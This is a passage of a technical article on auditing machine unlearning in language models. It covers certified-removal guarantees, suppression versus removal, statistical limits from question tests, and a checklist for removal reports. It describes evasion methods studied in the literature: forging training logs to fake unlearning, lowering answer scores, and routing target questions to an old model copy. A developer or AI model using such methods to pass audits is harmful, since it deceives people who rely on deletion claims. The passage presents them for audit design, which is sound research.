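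A guarantee can also fail because the model doesn't meet its assumptions. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test for this by training and editing a model many times. Each time, they include a random half of some candidate batches of data, remove them, and guess from the final model which batches they had included. If they guess better than chance, they can calculate a lower limit on ε. They tested one method that had a proof only for convex losses on a small image network, whose loss is not convex. The lower limit on ε was 142.5, far too high to offer any protection.

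Two methods whose proofs cover such networks passed the same audit, but passing doesn't confirm a guarantee. For one of them, the lower limit stayed near zero even with the guarantee weakened to an ε of 100,000, so the audit would probably miss many bad values. The audit also takes dozens of training runs, which is practical for a small image network but not for a large language model.

Even a valid proof may not cover the file that the developer releases. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that proofs concern a mathematical object, while software produces a file of rounded numbers. Under its scheme, the developer must certify that file, and withhold or repair it if the check is inconclusive.

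### Removing an example and removing a fact

Certified removal concerns a training example x, whereas a fact may appear in thousands of documents. If a developer removed one article about France by retraining without it, ε would be exactly 0 and the certificate would be correct, but the model would still answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

To remove the fact, the developer would have to find every document that states it. Removing many documents together also weakens the guarantee. In the method by Guo and colleagues, the worst-case error grows roughly with the square of the number of examples removed together, so it is about a million times larger for 1,000 examples than for one.

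Even finding every such document may not be enough. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which ends a piece of training data's influence on the weights, from suppression, which makes the model or the system around it less likely to output something. The paper argues that neither can replace the other. For example, a model might infer someone's health status by combining what it learned about similar people with details in a user's prompt. The paper also describes CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data contained no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw something very like him because the data included people's own photographs, for instance from Disney World.

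For facts, *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) sets the stricter goal that nobody should be able to deduce the removed fact from the facts that remain. If a model knows that Ana lives with her brother and also knows her brother's address, the developer has to delete one of those facts as well as Ana's address. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes this as working backward from the target fact to find which supporting facts to delete.

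Making Ana's address unavailable can conflict with showing that the document containing it has no influence on the model. A model that never trained on the document would still know the other two facts, so deleting one of them makes the edited model less like a model that never trained on the document. The developer therefore has to decide which claim to certify.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) found a similar conflict in the invented-author data. A model trained without a tenth of the authors still predicted the answers about them fairly well, with a loss between about 0.5 and 2, compared with about 8 for unfamiliar facts. Yang and Yeung attribute this to the dataset's style, which makes many answers easy to infer. When they required edited models to treat the removed facts as unfamiliar, all 16 candidates failed in each of three runs.

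### Matching the measures to the claims

The measures in the earlier sections support different claims, and some support none.

| Measure | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation curve | An expression claim for the tested questions at each number of ablations | Other questions, and repair of the ablated parts |
| Spread of a causal trace | No removal claim; it shows where restored values bring the answer back | Whether the weights can still supply the fact after an edit |
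| Sufficient set | In the original model, a target for the edit; in the edited model, evidence that the fact survives | Other sufficient sets that the search missed |
| Erasing mask | An expression claim for the model with the mask applied | Other questions, and small changes to the remaining weights |
| Relearning test | An effort claim for the texts, settings and amount of training tried | Other texts and larger budgets |

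None of the measurements can establish a training-data claim. That claim compares how likely two procedures are to produce each possible model, so it needs a proof about the procedures, which testing one edited model cannot provide.

Measurements of the original model can sometimes show that an edit was too small to erase the fact, because it disabled fewer parts than the lower limit on the size of the smallest erasing set.

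The difference between a mask and a certificate lies in how many cases each has to cover. To support an expression claim, a researcher needs only one mask and a list of questions that the masked model fails. An effort claim has a much wider scope:

for every question q and every change c within the budget, the edited model fails q after change c.

If keeping more parts of the network active never impairs recall, a mask that erases the fact closes every route to it through the remaining parts. This holds only for the tested questions and while the remaining weights stay unchanged. Another wording might use a different route, and a little training might open a new one.

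One surviving route refutes an effort claim. In the earlier example network, A and B can each supply "Paris" but C counteracts them. Ablating A stops the answer, but ablating C as well restores it, so a certificate whose budget allows one more ablation is wrong. The researcher should make the same change in a control model that never learned the fact, as in a relearning test.

Failing to find a surviving route proves much less, because searches miss things. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an edited model still has a sufficient set, and the search finds such sets 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a set survives is

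(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.29.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a fact remains in the network, and a search finds remaining facts 60% of the time. A failed search then lowers the chance that the fact remains to 29%, which is useful evidence but not enough to certify removal. Tests on planted facts can estimate the search's success rate, though the search may do worse on facts learned in pretraining.

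Tests that rely only on a model's answers are especially easy to fool. Yang and Yeung took models that had learned some invented facts and lowered the scores of the answer words by a fixed 10 points, leaving the knowledge intact. In 12 of 45 combinations of model and random seed, the altered model passed every test based on its answers. They also built a system that sent questions about the target facts to an older copy of the model and all other questions to the current one. Their screening test detected this system in 35 of the 45 cases. Retraining the model or inspecting its weights would expose the lowered scores, so an effort claim should include at least one of these methods in its budget.

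### What 300 questions without a recovery show

Suppose a researcher asks an edited model 300 questions about the address and it never gives the answer. If the true rate of recovery is p and the questions are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%.

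If the true recovery rate were above about 1%, 300 questions in a row without a recovery would occur less than 5% of the time. When there are no recoveries, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of questions. A single recovery among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to the kind of question the researcher sampled. If all 300 were direct questions in English, the result sets no limit for multiple-choice questions, questions in Korean or requests to reason step by step. It also sets no limit for the model after further training, since that would be a different model. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* reports that even ordinary questions in a new format can defeat a removal. Yang and Yeung tested edited models that looked adequate on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, the models' loss was 2.82 lower than if they had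 never learned the facts, which corresponds to a typical probability about 17 times as high.

The questions also have to be independent. If the 300 consist of ten basic questions with 30 slight rewordings each, and the rewordings always succeed or fail together, the researcher has only ten independent observations. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Yang and Yeung report both kinds of limit for one of their results. In 45 cases, their method for choosing among edited models never picked one that merely suppressed the facts, which gives an upper limit of 6.4%. But the cases came from only nine models, and counting each model once raises the limit to 28.3%.

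Choosing a model by its test result can make the result look better than it is. If the true recovery rate is 1%, a model has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 questions without a recovery. If a developer tests 20 such models, there is a 63% chance that at least one will do so. The developer should therefore choose the model first and then test it on fresh questions.

A limit of 1% is also weak protection against a persistent user. Someone who asks 500 independent questions of a model with a 1% recovery rate has a 99.3% chance of getting the address at least once. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would have to ask about 3 million questions without recovering the address.

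Some tests use too few facts to detect a failure. Yang and Yeung compared removed facts with facts that the model had never learned. With four of each, the lowest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. They were testing up to 20 edited models at once, which required a p-value of 0.0025 or less, so the test could not reject any model, however much it retained. It rejected none of 820 edited models, but rejected 498 when they used 16 never-learned facts instead of four.

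Passing such a test doesn't show that a model is like one that never learned the facts. Even after Yang and Yeung allowed for natural differences between retrained models, only 28.0% of the models that passed were close enough to count as equivalent.

### Why weights alone cannot prove unlearning

The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes checks of a model's weights as generally more reliable than checks of its behavior. But *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that training with or without an example can produce the same weights, so the weights alone can't prove whether the example was used.

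Each step of training changes the weights according to an average over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. A dishonest developer could find the steps in the training log that used x and replace those batches with others that lead to the same change. The new log describes a possible training run without x that ends at the same weights, apart from tiny numerical differences of the kind that occur anyway. The developer could then leave the model unchanged and claim to have unlearned x. Thudi and colleagues showed that this works for standard models and datasets. They conclude that a developer can prove only that it followed a particular procedure, and that an auditor must be able to check that procedure.

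Their argument concerns where the weights came from. No test of the weights can prove which documents the model trained on, but researchers don't need the training log to test whether it can supply an address. They can therefore still refute a claim that a fact was removed.

A developer can use cryptography to prove that it followed a removal procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer retrains the model without the deleted data and proves it did so, while keeping the data and weights secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a system that also proves a particular data point is no longer in the dataset. Such proofs could support a training-data claim about a named document. They wouldn't show that the developer had found every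 other document with the same address, and they require retraining, which is very expensive for a large model.

### Recent proposals for auditing language models

The natural comparison is with a retrained model, but developers rarely have one. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions of unlearning based on that comparison are therefore generally impossible to audit, and proposes a statistical test of independence that doesn't need a retrained model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much knowledge remains in a model's internal values. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, higher estimates were associated with more successful attacks, so a developer could use the measure to identify an effort claim that is likely to fail.

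Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want developers to give people evidence that a deletion took place. Their evidence is the average, over the words or word pieces of an answer, of

log(probability in the original model) − log(probability in the edited model).

If the original model gave each piece of the address a probability of 0.5 and the edited model gives it 0.01, the gap in log probability is ln 50, or about 3.9. The gap should be large for the removed data and near zero for everything else. A test of eleven removal methods on this measure and on forgetting, preserving other knowledge and hiding which data the developer had removed found that no method did well on all four.

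They then trained the edited models further to widen the gap where it was too small. To hide the gap from users, the deployed system has the original model write a draft, rejects the draft if its gap is too large, and tries again with the rejected words blocked. This improved the scores, but it is poor evidence of removal, because a developer can create a large gap by suppressing the answer, and the deployed system still contains the original model with the address in its weights. At most, the result supports an expression claim about the whole system. The same is true of *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026), in which a model keeps revising its response until a separate checker accepts it.

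Bogen and colleagues point out that a law may require the removal of particular data, or only that users not see certain outputs. They recommend that policymakers decide what counts as a reasonable effort in each area instead of expecting perfect results. A filter might be acceptable for a model that users reach only through the developer's own service, but it offers no protection once someone else has the weights.

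Yang and Yeung's first standard for removal was unusable because models retrained without the target facts, which should have passed, met the whole standard in only 1 of 45 cases. After they reset the thresholds to match those retrained models, 38 of the 820 edited models passed, in 15 of the 45 cases. The verdict in the other 30 cases was "uncertified". A certificate needs that option because, without it, a developer with only inconclusive evidence must either overstate the evidence or declare a failure that no test has shown.

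### What a removal report should state

A report on the removal of a fact should contain:

- The fact as a subject, relation and object, the documents removed, and any known facts from which someone could infer it.
- The claim: expression, effort or training data.
- The exact file tested, including its numerical precision, and whether the deployed system also contains the original model or a filter that stores the fact.
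- The removal procedure, with any proof that the developer followed it. If the report claims certified removal, it should give ε, δ and the assumptions behind them, and explain why the model meets those assumptions.
- For each kind of question, how the researchers sampled the questions, how many were independent, how they scored the answers, how many recovered the fact, and the 95% upper limit.
- The number of edited models the developer tried, and whether the final questions were new.
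- The budget for recovery attempts, including access to the weights, retraining texts, learning rates, training steps and computing time, with the best recovery achieved.
- The searches for surviving sets, including the parts counted, the replacement values, and how often the same search finds planted facts.
- The results of every test on the original model and, where possible, on several models that never learned the fact.
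- The effect on control facts and general ability.
- The verdict for each claim: supported, refuted or uncertified.
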